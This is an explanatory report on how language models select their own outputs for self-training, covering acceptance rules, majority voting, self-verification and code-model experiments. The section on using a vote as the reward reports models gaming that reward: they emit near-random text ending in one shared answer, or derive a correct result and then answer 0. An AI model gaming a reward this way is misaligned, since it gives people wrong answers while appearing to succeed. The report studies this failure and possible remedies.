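# How a Model Can Choose Which of Its Own Outputs to Train On, and Whether Novelty Is a Good Test

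## The self-training loop and its acceptance rule

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from labels or text it produced itself. In the older form, a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then trains on some of those labels. A language model instead writes solutions, explanations, programs or new exercises, and its developers train it further on a selection of what it wrote. Self-training is attractive mostly because it costs less than paying skilled people, who also write slowly. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes high-quality training data as increasingly scarce. However, a model's output contains mistakes, and training on a mistake makes the model more likely to repeat it.

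The outcome therefore depends on the *acceptance rule*, the test that determines whether an output enters training and with what weight. A *self-training loop* is the repeated cycle of writing outputs, accepting some of them and training on those. *Update text* is text that a model writes, or selects and restates, for its own training.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · … To produce text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

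Training uses the same probabilities on text that already exists. A program compares them with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely. Other tokens become less likely because the probabilities must sum to one. The model uses the same parameters for all texts, so the adjustment also affects its predictions on similar texts. This is why training can help with problems the model hasn't seen, but it also spreads bad habits as easily as good ones.

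The rest of this report uses four terms from information theory. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text, s(x) = −log p(x), so high surprisal means that the model predicted the text badly. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the surprisal of that token is about 0.15 bits (using logarithms to base 2). "Lyon", at 0.01, has about 6.6 bits. *Perplexity* converts the average surprisal per token into a number of equally likely options, 2^(s(x)/n) for a text of n tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing evenly among eight tokens each time. *Entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the average surprisal of text drawn from p itself, and it is low when a model writes nearly the same thing every time. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)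 log(p(x)/q(x)), is the average extra surprisal from using q instead of p to predict text drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical.

Developers train on accepted text in two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues ordinary training on a chosen set of examples, which lowers their surprisal. *Reinforcement learning* gives each of the model's own outputs a numerical score, the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

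### One turn of the loop

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a simple self-training loop. The current model writes programs for a fixed set of prompts, and an acceptance rule scores each program. Fine-tuning for 3,000 steps on 5,000 accepted programs produces the next model, which writes the next round's programs. They ran the loop for five rounds and tried several acceptance rules.

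One of their rules asked only whether a program compiles, and the model kept writing until 5,000 programs had passed. Another used the model's own perplexity: it wrote 20,000 candidates and the rule kept the quarter that the model found most predictable. The compile test is an *outside check*, since it stays the same when the model changes. The perplexity test is a *self-gate*, computed by the very model that wrote the programs. (Every version of the loop ended below its starting accuracy, so the procedure is a clear illustration rather than a recipe.)

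### What acceptance does to the distribution

Suppose first that the model has no acceptance rule and trains on everything it writes. Song and colleagues show that this training minimises the divergence between the model's samples and the model. That divergence is already zero before training starts, so in the ideal case training doesn't change the model.

Real training runs depart from the ideal because samples are finite and the usual settings for generating text cut off the least likely tokens, which is already a mild form of selection. The departure can make the model better or worse. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on its own unfiltered solutions and found that it got worse at coding. They also cite an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, in which training on unchecked output improved code generation.

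Now add a rule. Write x for the prompt, c for a candidate output and r(x,c) for the chance that the rule accepts it. Song and colleagues give the distribution of accepted outputs as

q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x,c) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(c|x) · r(x,c).

Z(x) is the share of outputs that the rule accepts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again. The rest of the formula reweights the outputs, so those with high r make up a larger share of the training set than of the model's original outputs, and those with low r a smaller share. The next model learns to imitate q.

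Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right. A rule that accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones lets through 540 right and 120 wrong, so the accepted set is 82% right. A rule that accepts 70% of both lets through 420 right and 280 wrong, so the accepted set is still 60% right, even though the rule rejected 300 outputs. How much a rule improves the accepted set therefore depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, not on how many outputs it rejects. The odds of right to wrong start at 1.5 to 1. The first rule multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the second multiplies them by 0.7/0.7 = 1.

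The 30% acceptance rate is an average over all wrong outputs, and whether further rounds help depends on what produces it. If the rule is noisy and passes each wrong output with a chance of 0.3, further rounds keep helping. If the next model also reproduced the accepted set exactly and the rule kept the same two rates, the odds would triple again and 93% of the second accepted set would be right. But if the rule is deterministic and the 120 wrong outputs are of a sort that it always passes, then after one round the model writes only things that pass. The rule then accepts everything, and accuracy stays at 82% however long the loop runs. This follows from the fixed point that Song and colleagues derive, where probability collects on the outputs with the highest r, including any wrong outputs that score as well as the right ones.

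*Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), a forum essay, had reached much the same conclusion without the algebra. It considers a model that trains on its own short stories and claims that the filter's quality caps performance, so improvement ends once the filter can no longer tell the model's stories apart. The commenter gwern replied that this view is narrow and that the better question is where new information comes from. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has hardly any filter, yet self-play kept improving it because the rules of the game determine who won and search finds better moves. Repeated sampling from a model that lacks a fact, such as the gender of a French noun, will not supply it. On gwern's account, training on one's own samples can bring out an ability that was already there, but this mostly works only once.

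In the formula, harsimony's ceiling is a limit on r, which is what the rule can tell apart. gwern's is a limit on p, because an output with zero probability still has zero probability after it is multiplied by r. harsimony's ceiling seems right to me for a loop whose only outside input is the rule. If a simulator or a search procedure is added, the samples themselves improve and the ceiling can move.

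Strictness also has a drawback, which is reflected in Z(x). Lee and Liang had the model judge each of its solutions in three ways, up to five times each, and kept a solution only if every judgment was favourable. Stricter judging did not always help, because with few candidates per question it left too little to train on. In mathematics, the best results came from combining the strictest setting with the largest number of candidates, eight per question.

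### Where the rule can act

The simplest rule either keeps an output or drops it. This works with any training method, but it treats a solution that barely passed the same as one that passed easily. The usual alternative is to weight the outputs. *CLS* (2022), a paper on image classification, describes schemes that give more weight in training to examples with high-confidence labels and less to those with doubtful ones. On average, giving an output a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as including it in training with probability 0.3, so the reweighting formula covers both rules.

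Reinforcement learning goes beyond the formula by lowering the probability of low-reward outputs. Keeping and dropping cannot do this, because training never uses a dropped output. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the training program subtracts the average reward of a group of outputs from each output's reward, so outputs below the average get a negative weight. Wang and colleagues then multiply these weights by a measure of how poorly a small model, fitted to the previous round, predicts the text.

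An acceptance rule can also apply to a whole update: train the model, measure the result, then keep it or go back to an earlier version. This can catch faults that no single output reveals, such as a slow loss of variety, but rejecting a round also discards its good examples. Wang and colleagues stop the loop when two rounds in a row add too little that is new. Lee and Liang chose among saved versions of their model by its scores on validation benchmarks. Although their filter uses no known answers, benchmarks such as MATH500 do, so this choice is a second acceptance rule that relies on an outside check. It probably provides little information compared with thousands of filtered solutions, since there are only a few saved versions to choose from.

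### From pseudo-labels to self-play

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) counts self-training among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. An influential example in language processing is *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995), which used it to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of "plant". He labelled the 82 with "life" nearby as the living thing and the 106 with "manufacturing" nearby as the factory, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on the labelled uses picked up further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment".

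Yarowsky then ran the classifier over the whole collection, added to the training examples any uses it tagged with a probability above a threshold, and repeated the process until the set of untagged uses stopped changing. Accuracy in tests exceeded 96%. He also used the fact that a word nearly always keeps one sense within a document to extend tags to new examples and correct wrong ones.

Labels that a classifier assigns to its own training data are now known as pseudo-labels. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, dropped the acceptance threshold. His network treated its most probable class for every unlabelled image as the true label, and trained on labelled and unlabelled images together. He set the weight of the pseudo-labels to zero early in training and then raised it gradually, because a high weight too soon disturbs learning even on the labelled images. On handwritten digits, with 600 labelled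 examples, pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

Lee accepted every image but still selected among labels, by taking the top class for each image and ignoring the others. His result therefore need not contradict the argument by Amini and colleagues that pseudo-labelling everything after the first iteration would return a classifier that performs just like the one it started from. Taking only the top class pushes the network towards certainty, and the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled digits fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Whether greater certainty means greater accuracy depends on the data. Greater certainty helps most when the classes form well-separated clusters.

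With large language models, self-training moved from generating labels to generating whole texts. In *Self-Instruct* (Yizhong Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model writes new instructions with examples of how to carry them out, then trains on them. The best-known part of its filter drops any new instruction that has a ROUGE-L score above 0.7 against one already kept. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), that threshold removes about half of what the model generates, while a threshold of 0.85 removes roughly a fifth. This early and widely copied rule tests whether an instruction is novel, but it does not check whether the accompanying answer is correct.

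*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, tests only correctness. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes a rationale, a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The rationale is kept if its answer matches the known one. Each round fine-tunes the original model on the kept rationales, rather than continuing from the latest model, to avoid overfitting. The fine-tuned model then writes the next set of rationales. Zelikman and colleagues point out that filtering this way is roughly equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a match and zero otherwise.

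The loop stalls on questions the model never gets right, because none of its outputs for them pass. For those questions, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for a rationale that leads to it. If the rationale passes the same acceptance rule, STaR trains the model on it with the hint removed. A model that initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of numbers with up to five digits after 16 rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, a model with six billion parameters scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

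The rule is weak because it checks the answer but not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a rationale that ends in a blind guess passes one time in five. When the prompt includes a hint, the model can reach the right answer through almost any argument.

STaR also needs a stock of questions with answers, which the questioner–solver loops of 2025 and 2026 try to do without. In these loops, one copy of a model, the questioner, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them. Wang and colleagues describe the rule of R-Zero, a 2025 system. The solver answers each question several times, the most frequent answer is treated as correct, and p̂ is the share of answers that match it. The questioner's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers match and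 zero when all of them do, which steers the questioner towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

*SeRL* (2025) filters new problems with several separate rules. It drops problems whose ROUGE-L overlap with an existing one exceeds 0.7, problems shorter than three words or longer than 150, and problems with words like "graph" or "picture" that refer to something the model cannot see. It also drops problems where the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer is very high or very low. Both systems use agreement among the solver's own answers in place of an answer key.

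## Confidence and agreement as grounds for trust

R-Zero and SeRL rely on agreement, one of four signals that developers can compute from a model about its own output and use as a self-gate. The other three are low perplexity, a probability that the answer is true, and a fresh attempt at verification.

### The four signals

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to its own text. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes two scores from it. The summed score adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, Σ log p(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), where q is the question. The average score divides that sum by the number of tokens. It equals the negative logarithm of perplexity, so choosing answers with a high average score is the same as choosing answers with low perplexity, as Song and colleagues did with programs. The two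 scores can rank answers differently. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a higher summed score than a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6, because 0.6³ is about 0.22, but the three-token answer has the higher average score.

A majority vote takes the most common final answer among N samples:

y* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = a]

Here 1[yᵢ = a] equals one if sample i ends in answer a and zero otherwise. The share of samples that agree with y*, which R-Zero calls p̂, can serve as a confidence score. The wording of a solution doesn't affect the vote, so an unusual derivation counts as much as a conventional one. Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for essays.

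The third signal is a probability that the answer is true. A model can state one in words ("I am 90% sure"). Alternatively, the developer shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has probability 0.45 and "False" 0.15, the result is 0.75. Earlier studies that Phalod reviews found that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on the prompt's wording and on how researchers extract the number.

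In a fresh attempt at verification, the model gets a new prompt and can work through the solution before reaching a verdict. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ask for this verdict several times and use the share of "correct" verdicts as the score. This takes the most compute of the four methods, but it is the only one that can find a particular mistake, such as a dropped minus sign.

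### What a majority vote does

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right:

P = Σ C(N,k) pᵏ (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from N/2, rounded up, to N

C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of N samples. With nine samples, the vote is right when at least five of them are. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 73% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time. With 99 samples, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer is more likely, and when that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more certain.

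When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote among the model's samples. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will usually win when the errors are scattered over ten different answers, but it will usually lose, given enough samples, when 45% of the samples share one wrong answer.

The independence assumption is the weak point. The program draws each sample separately, but all the samples come from the same parameters, trained on the same text. A misconception in one sample is therefore likely to turn up in the others, and p varies from question to question. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 60%, as before. A vote over nine samples is almost always right on the first half but right only about 10% of the time on the second, so voting lowers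 the model's average accuracy to about 55%.

This happens with real models too. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that penalises overconfident and low-agreement samples instead of relying on the majority. Yu's slides on the method show a large gap between majority-vote accuracy and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is right. This means the right answer is often among the samples but loses the vote.

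### When a model judges better than it writes

A common explanation of why self-training can work is that checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this a positive *generation–verification gap* and expect it in mathematics, games and tasks with a definite goal. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, whereas checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Checking is no easier for a fact such as a birth date, because a model that has learned the wrong date will probably use the same wrong date to check its answer.

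One way to measure the gap is to subtract the accuracy of all outputs from the accuracy of the accepted ones. Even a poor judge can be useful if its gap is positive. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the first rule had a gap of 22 points.

Phalod tested how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones, without any training. He ran five models of roughly one to eight billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. His main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would achieve 0.5. (Phalod calls the method self-verification, although the model writes no check and the score comes from a single token.)

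On ARC-Challenge, switching from the average score to P(True) raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the switch raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and it lowered that of TinyLlama, the smallest model, from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC of 0.363 means that P(True) is higher for wrong answers than for right ones more often than not, so filtering with it would make the training data worse. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the largest model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did worse with P(True) than with the average score on both benchmarks. The wording of the question also mattered. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, one prompt gave an AUROC of 0.548 and another gave 0.620, compared with 0.611 for the average score.

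These results fit the idea that a model can catch slips in reasoning more easily than misconceptions it has learned. But Phalod warns that two benchmarks aren't enough to isolate the cause. He also found that the summed score, which requires no extra computation, was often the better choice on TruthfulQA.

Qi and colleagues went further and trained models on their own verdicts. Their main test used logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, so the researchers could compare self-verification with an *oracle*, an acceptance rule that uses the true answer.

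A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution repeatedly. A solution counted as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold τ, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts did. The researchers discarded the rest. They then trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of a good solution relative to a bad one for the same puzzle. The training puzzles had two or three people and the test puzzles had two to eight.

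| Accuracy after one round (Qi and colleagues) | Before training | Self-verification, best τ | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

Self-verification achieved about 60% of the oracle's gain for the two larger models. For the smallest model, three of the four thresholds lowered accuracy. The table slightly overstates the benefit of self-verification because it shows the best of four thresholds, and finding the best one requires known answers. A high threshold made the verdicts more accurate but left fewer examples to train on, and at τ = 0.8 the 12B model gained nothing.

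More rounds of self-verification helped the 4B model only a little. After three, it reached 44.1%, still below a single oracle round. One round of self-verification followed by one oracle round brought it to 53.2%, so it could have learned much more from these puzzles than it did by relying on its own verdicts. The 12B model came closest to the oracle, at 52.8%, when it revised solutions it had judged wrong and trained on the before-and-after pairs.

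The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. After training on a broad set of reasoning questions, including proofs and open-ended science questions, the 4B model improved by 1.6 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and lost 0.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably judge open-ended solutions, but note that the change of questions could also be responsible.

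In Lee and Liang's filter, the model makes three judgments to find different faults. First, it guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question, which catches solutions that answer a different question. Second, it checks for errors of fact or logic. Third, it judges whether the solution is correct.

Requiring unanimous approval is strict when there are fifteen verdicts, five of each kind. If the verdicts were independent, a solution that passes each check 95% of the time would pass all fifteen 46% of the time, and one that passes each check 70% of the time would pass all fifteen about 0.5% of the time. But the verdicts, like votes, all come from the same model, so they are not independent, and a wrong solution that the model approves every time still enters the training set.

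Training Qwen3-4B on the accepted solutions raised its scores on two mathematics contests from 59.3% to 69.3% and from 39.3% to 46.0%, an average gain of 8.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 16.7 points, which is the sum of the two gains. Training with a simpler filter, which checked only whether the solution was correct, raised scores by 4.9 points on average. Lee and Liang conclude that the structure of the checks matters, but the simpler filter also used a third as many verdicts, which may explain part of the difference.

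Applying the full filter at test time, without any training, helped the 4B model nearly as much as training did, but it needed up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model needed only one, and had in effect learned to produce directly what the filter would have selected.

### Sharpening, with and without a filter

A second account describes self-training as *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already rates highly. This improves accuracy when the right answer is already the most likely one but the model doesn't always produce it. Sharpening needs no new information, and it strengthens wrong answers just as effectively if the model rates them highly.

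A program can sharpen a model's output without training it by lowering the *temperature*, a setting T that replaces each token's probability p(v) with p(v)^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which changes two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. If the model then learns to imitate those samples exactly and the process repeats, the first answer's probability rises to 84% and then 96%.

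Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, use this effect in a loop that accepts every output. The model writes one response to each question at a temperature below one, trains on it at temperature one, and then writes the next batch with its new parameters. The sampling temperature gradually rises to one. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, at its best temperature. Their score averages pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks.

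Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 43.7 to 55.0, and Qwen2.5-7B from 44.1 to 50.7. For the other seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. The temperature schedule was essential. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B sampled at temperature one throughout, it reached only 44.6, about what the untrained model achieves with a well-chosen temperature. This fits fairly well with the earlier argument that training on a model's own unaltered samples should change little.

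If each round matched its samples perfectly, the procedure would be equivalent to lowering the original model's temperature, so it could not beat the best temperature setting. Li and colleagues attribute the gain over that setting to shared parameters, because training on one response also changes predictions elsewhere. They compared the models before and after training at 240 points in partly written solutions. At seven of them, the most likely next token had changed, which no temperature setting can achieve. But pass@1 rose by 16.8 points and pass@32 by only 6.9, so much of the gain came from more often producing answers the original model could already reach.

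*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler version, the Simple Self-Distillation that Lee and Liang cite. The model wrote one program for each of about 10,000 competition problems. The researchers removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, ran no tests, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. Changing the temperature of the original 30B model, without fine-tuning, raised its score to at most 43.5%.

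Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of position in a program. After "if n ==", usually only one value is right, and any other token is a mistake. At the start of a function, a loop and a recursive call may both lead to a solution. A low temperature prevents mistakes at the first kind of position but removes useful variety at the second, while a high temperature keeps the variety but allows the mistakes. They sampled at an altered temperature and also *truncated* the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens at each step. Training on those samples teaches the model to avoid the discarded tokens while keeping several good options where they exist. Consistent with this explanation, pass@5 on the hardest problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

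This procedure has no filter for whole programs, and which tokens truncation keeps has little to do with whether a program works. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of two without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%, provided the trained model used truncation when tested.

Lee and Liang, by contrast, found that training on unfiltered solutions made Qwen3-4B worse at coding. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with mild truncation, and the two studies also used different problems and different versions of the model. The temperature is a plausible reason for the different results, but neither study tests it. The successes without a filter all used a sampling distribution deliberately different from the one in training, a model that already solved many of the problems, and a limited amount of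 training. Li and colleagues' coding runs improved at first and then deteriorated.

### A vote as the reward

The best-documented failure over long training comes from using a majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of problems and tested it on recent mathematics contests. At each training step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of one if its answer matched the most common answer to that problem, and zero otherwise.

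In the early results, accuracy peaked at about double its starting level on all three training sets. On two of them, the peak equalled that of ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the level achieved with known answers. These results call for some caution because they come from a single model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for success without labels as unsettled, and cites studies in which gains came from test problems leaking into the training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

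On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with known answers kept improving. The same thing happened on MATH, one of the easier sets, after more than two passes through the data. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. All 32 solutions earn the full reward if they end in the same answer, and the model can achieve that very easily by giving one answer to every problem.

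*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) records what looks like an intermediate stage. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with the same kind of reward, was asked how much sugar a solution needed. It derived the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right result for a problem about a spinning wheel and then answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models.

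A proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains part of this failure. Under the paper's assumptions, a vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards one, whether or not that answer is right. That alone would entrench existing errors but leave correct majority answers intact. Shafayat and colleagues observed a worse collapse, in which the model gave the same answer to all questions and so lost the correct majority answers too.

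The amount of data seems to determine which of the two happens. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of one contest, the model settled on one answer per problem and its accuracy stayed high. Every sample then earns the average reward, so the parameters stop changing. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep appearing, and the researchers conjecture that the constant pressure towards agreement pushes the model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

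They tried three remedies. The first was to stop training early, using known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems to find when accuracy peaked. This worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick by how strongly the original model's samples agreed. Training did not collapse over three passes through this subset, and accuracy came close to that of training with known answers on the full set.

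The third remedy was to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with continually updated votes. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong, but the model could no longer increase its reward by changing the majority answer.

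## Judges that change with the model, and checks that do not

Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels had the advantage of not changing with the model. A theorem by Song and colleagues describes one way a judge that changes with the model can fail. Their experiment on code models is often harder to reconcile with their conclusions than they suggest.

### When a self-gate stops filtering

The theorem starts from the reweighting formula, q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x,c) / Z(x). In a self-gate, the acceptance probability r can change with every round of training. Suppose that, for a given prompt x, the gate assigns the same acceptance probability κ(x) to practically every output the model is likely to write. Three steps follow:

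1. Z(x) is the average of r over the model's outputs. The average of a constant is that constant, so Z(x) = κ(x).
2. Substituting this into the formula gives q(c|x) = p(c|x) · κ(x) / κ(x) = p(c|x).
3. The accepted outputs therefore have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones, and training on them is the same as training on everything.

A gate has no effect if it accepts every output the model writes with the same probability, whatever that probability is above zero. Accepting a random quarter of the outputs is equivalent to accepting all of them, except that the developer has to generate four times as much text. The gate's ability to reject outputs that the model never writes makes no difference either.

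The assumption is plausible when a judge has reached its maximum score, as the majority vote did when Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, or when a model's outputs for a prompt have become nearly identical. It is much less plausible for a gate that ranks varied outputs and keeps the top quarter, because the gate always discards the rest. If the ranking has lost its connection with correctness but still favours short programs, r isn't constant and the theorem doesn't apply. Training then pushes the model towards short programs, which may be worse than using no filter.

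The proof does not depend on the judge and the model sharing parameters. A compiler that passes everything the model writes also filters nothing. But if the model later starts to write broken programs, the compiler will reject them, while a self-gate may have changed in a way that lets them through.

Song and colleagues also prove a lemma about the favourable case, in which a model's reviews stay close to those of an outside judge. Suppose that the two acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, and that the outside judge accepts at least a share z₀ of the model's outputs for every prompt. If q_A is the distribution accepted by the model's review and q_H the one accepted by the outside judge, then

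Σ |q_A(c|x) − q_H(c|x)| ≤ 2ε / z₀.

The bound has two parts, each at most ε/z₀. One comes from the different scores for individual outputs, and the other from the different total share accepted, which changes the divisor Z. With ε = 0.02 and z₀ = 0.5, the sum is at most 0.08, so at most half of that, or 4% of the probability, has moved to different outputs. If the outside judge accepts only one output in 20, the same ε allows up to 40% to move. Small errors in review therefore matter most on hard tasks, where few outputs should pass.

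The condition as stated is much stricter than the derivation requires. One program that completely fools the reviewer makes ε equal to one and the bound useless, however unlikely the model is to write it. The derivation requires only the average disagreement over the outputs the model writes for a prompt, which a developer can estimate by sending a sample of them to the outside judge. The developer has to repeat the estimate each round, because training moves probability towards outputs the reviewer overrates.

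### Four code models over five rounds

The experiment used SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). Besides the compile and perplexity rules, Song and colleagues tried a "quality" rule that rejects short or repetitive programs, and a binary self-gate. The self-gate shows the model a problem and a program, computes log P("good") − log P("bad"), and keeps the top-scoring quarter of 20,000 programs. This score is P(True) on a different scale and with different words.

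The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. "Best" means the rule of each kind with the highest final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Start | Round 5, no rule | Round 5, best outside check | Round 5, best self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 (compile) | 10.4 / 5.8 (binary) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 (compile) | 12.2 / 7.1 (binary) |
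| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 (quality) | 12.2 / 6.6 (binary) |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 (compile) | 13.4 / 17.5 (perplexity) |

The compile check changed which programs went into training but did not prevent the decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder at round 5, it raised the share of accepted programs that run from 33.4% to 89.8%, while the share under the self-gate was 32.0%. However, "run" seems to include programs that do not run cleanly. In a separate breakdown of 500 programs from a compile-filtered loop, 89.4% passed, but only 11.4% ran cleanly, and the other 78.0% stopped because they tried to import a missing library.

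Compiling is also weak evidence that a program solves its problem. At round 5, about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed the check. If 10% of all the programs were correct and all of those compiled, only about 11% of the accepted programs would be correct. By the theorem's standard, the compile check itself did little to separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

The selection rule cannot explain the whole decline, though. SantaCoder went from solving 28 HumanEval+ problems to 15 after one round, whether it used the compile rule, the quality rule or no rule. Ideally, training a model on all of its own outputs would leave it unchanged, so a fall of nearly half suggests a problem with the training procedure, perhaps that it ran for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs.

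Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training on code requires outside verification rather than self-review. But the binary self-gate had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. At least three explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation is chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and the self-gate led the best outside check by only four or five in each of the three models. The paper describes 200 samples per problem, but every score is a whole number of problems out of 164, as a single attempt at each would give. With one attempt, a lead of four or five is within ordinary sampling error. The ranking also changed between rounds. At round 4, the self-gate solved fewer problems than the compile check on SantaCoder (10 to 16) and fewer than training with no rule on StarCoder2 (18 to 20). In another test, the researchers reversed some of the compile check's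 decisions at random. The model kept 4% of its original HumanEval score with 5% of decisions reversed, but 26% with 20% reversed, slightly more than with none reversed. More noise is unlikely to help, so single runs probably vary a great deal.

Selectivity is another possible explanation, since the self-gate kept one program in four while the compile check kept nine in ten. A moderately informative judge that can choose the best quarter may well do better than a perfectly stable one that removes only the worst tenth.

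Finally, the model's judgments of its programs may contain useful information, as P(True) did on some of Phalod's benchmarks. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, which only covers a gate that no longer distinguishes between outputs. The binary gate kept exactly a quarter of the programs every round, so we can't tell from its acceptance rate whether it still distinguished between them.

Isolating the effect of a changing judge would require keeping the binary rule and its 25% cut but having the original model do the scoring in every round. None of the paper's strategies does this. The MBPP+ results don't settle the matter either, since no rule beat both the selected outside check and the selected self-gate on StarCoder2 and Code Llama. I think the experiment is good evidence that this training procedure damages models, but weak evidence about which kind of judge is better.

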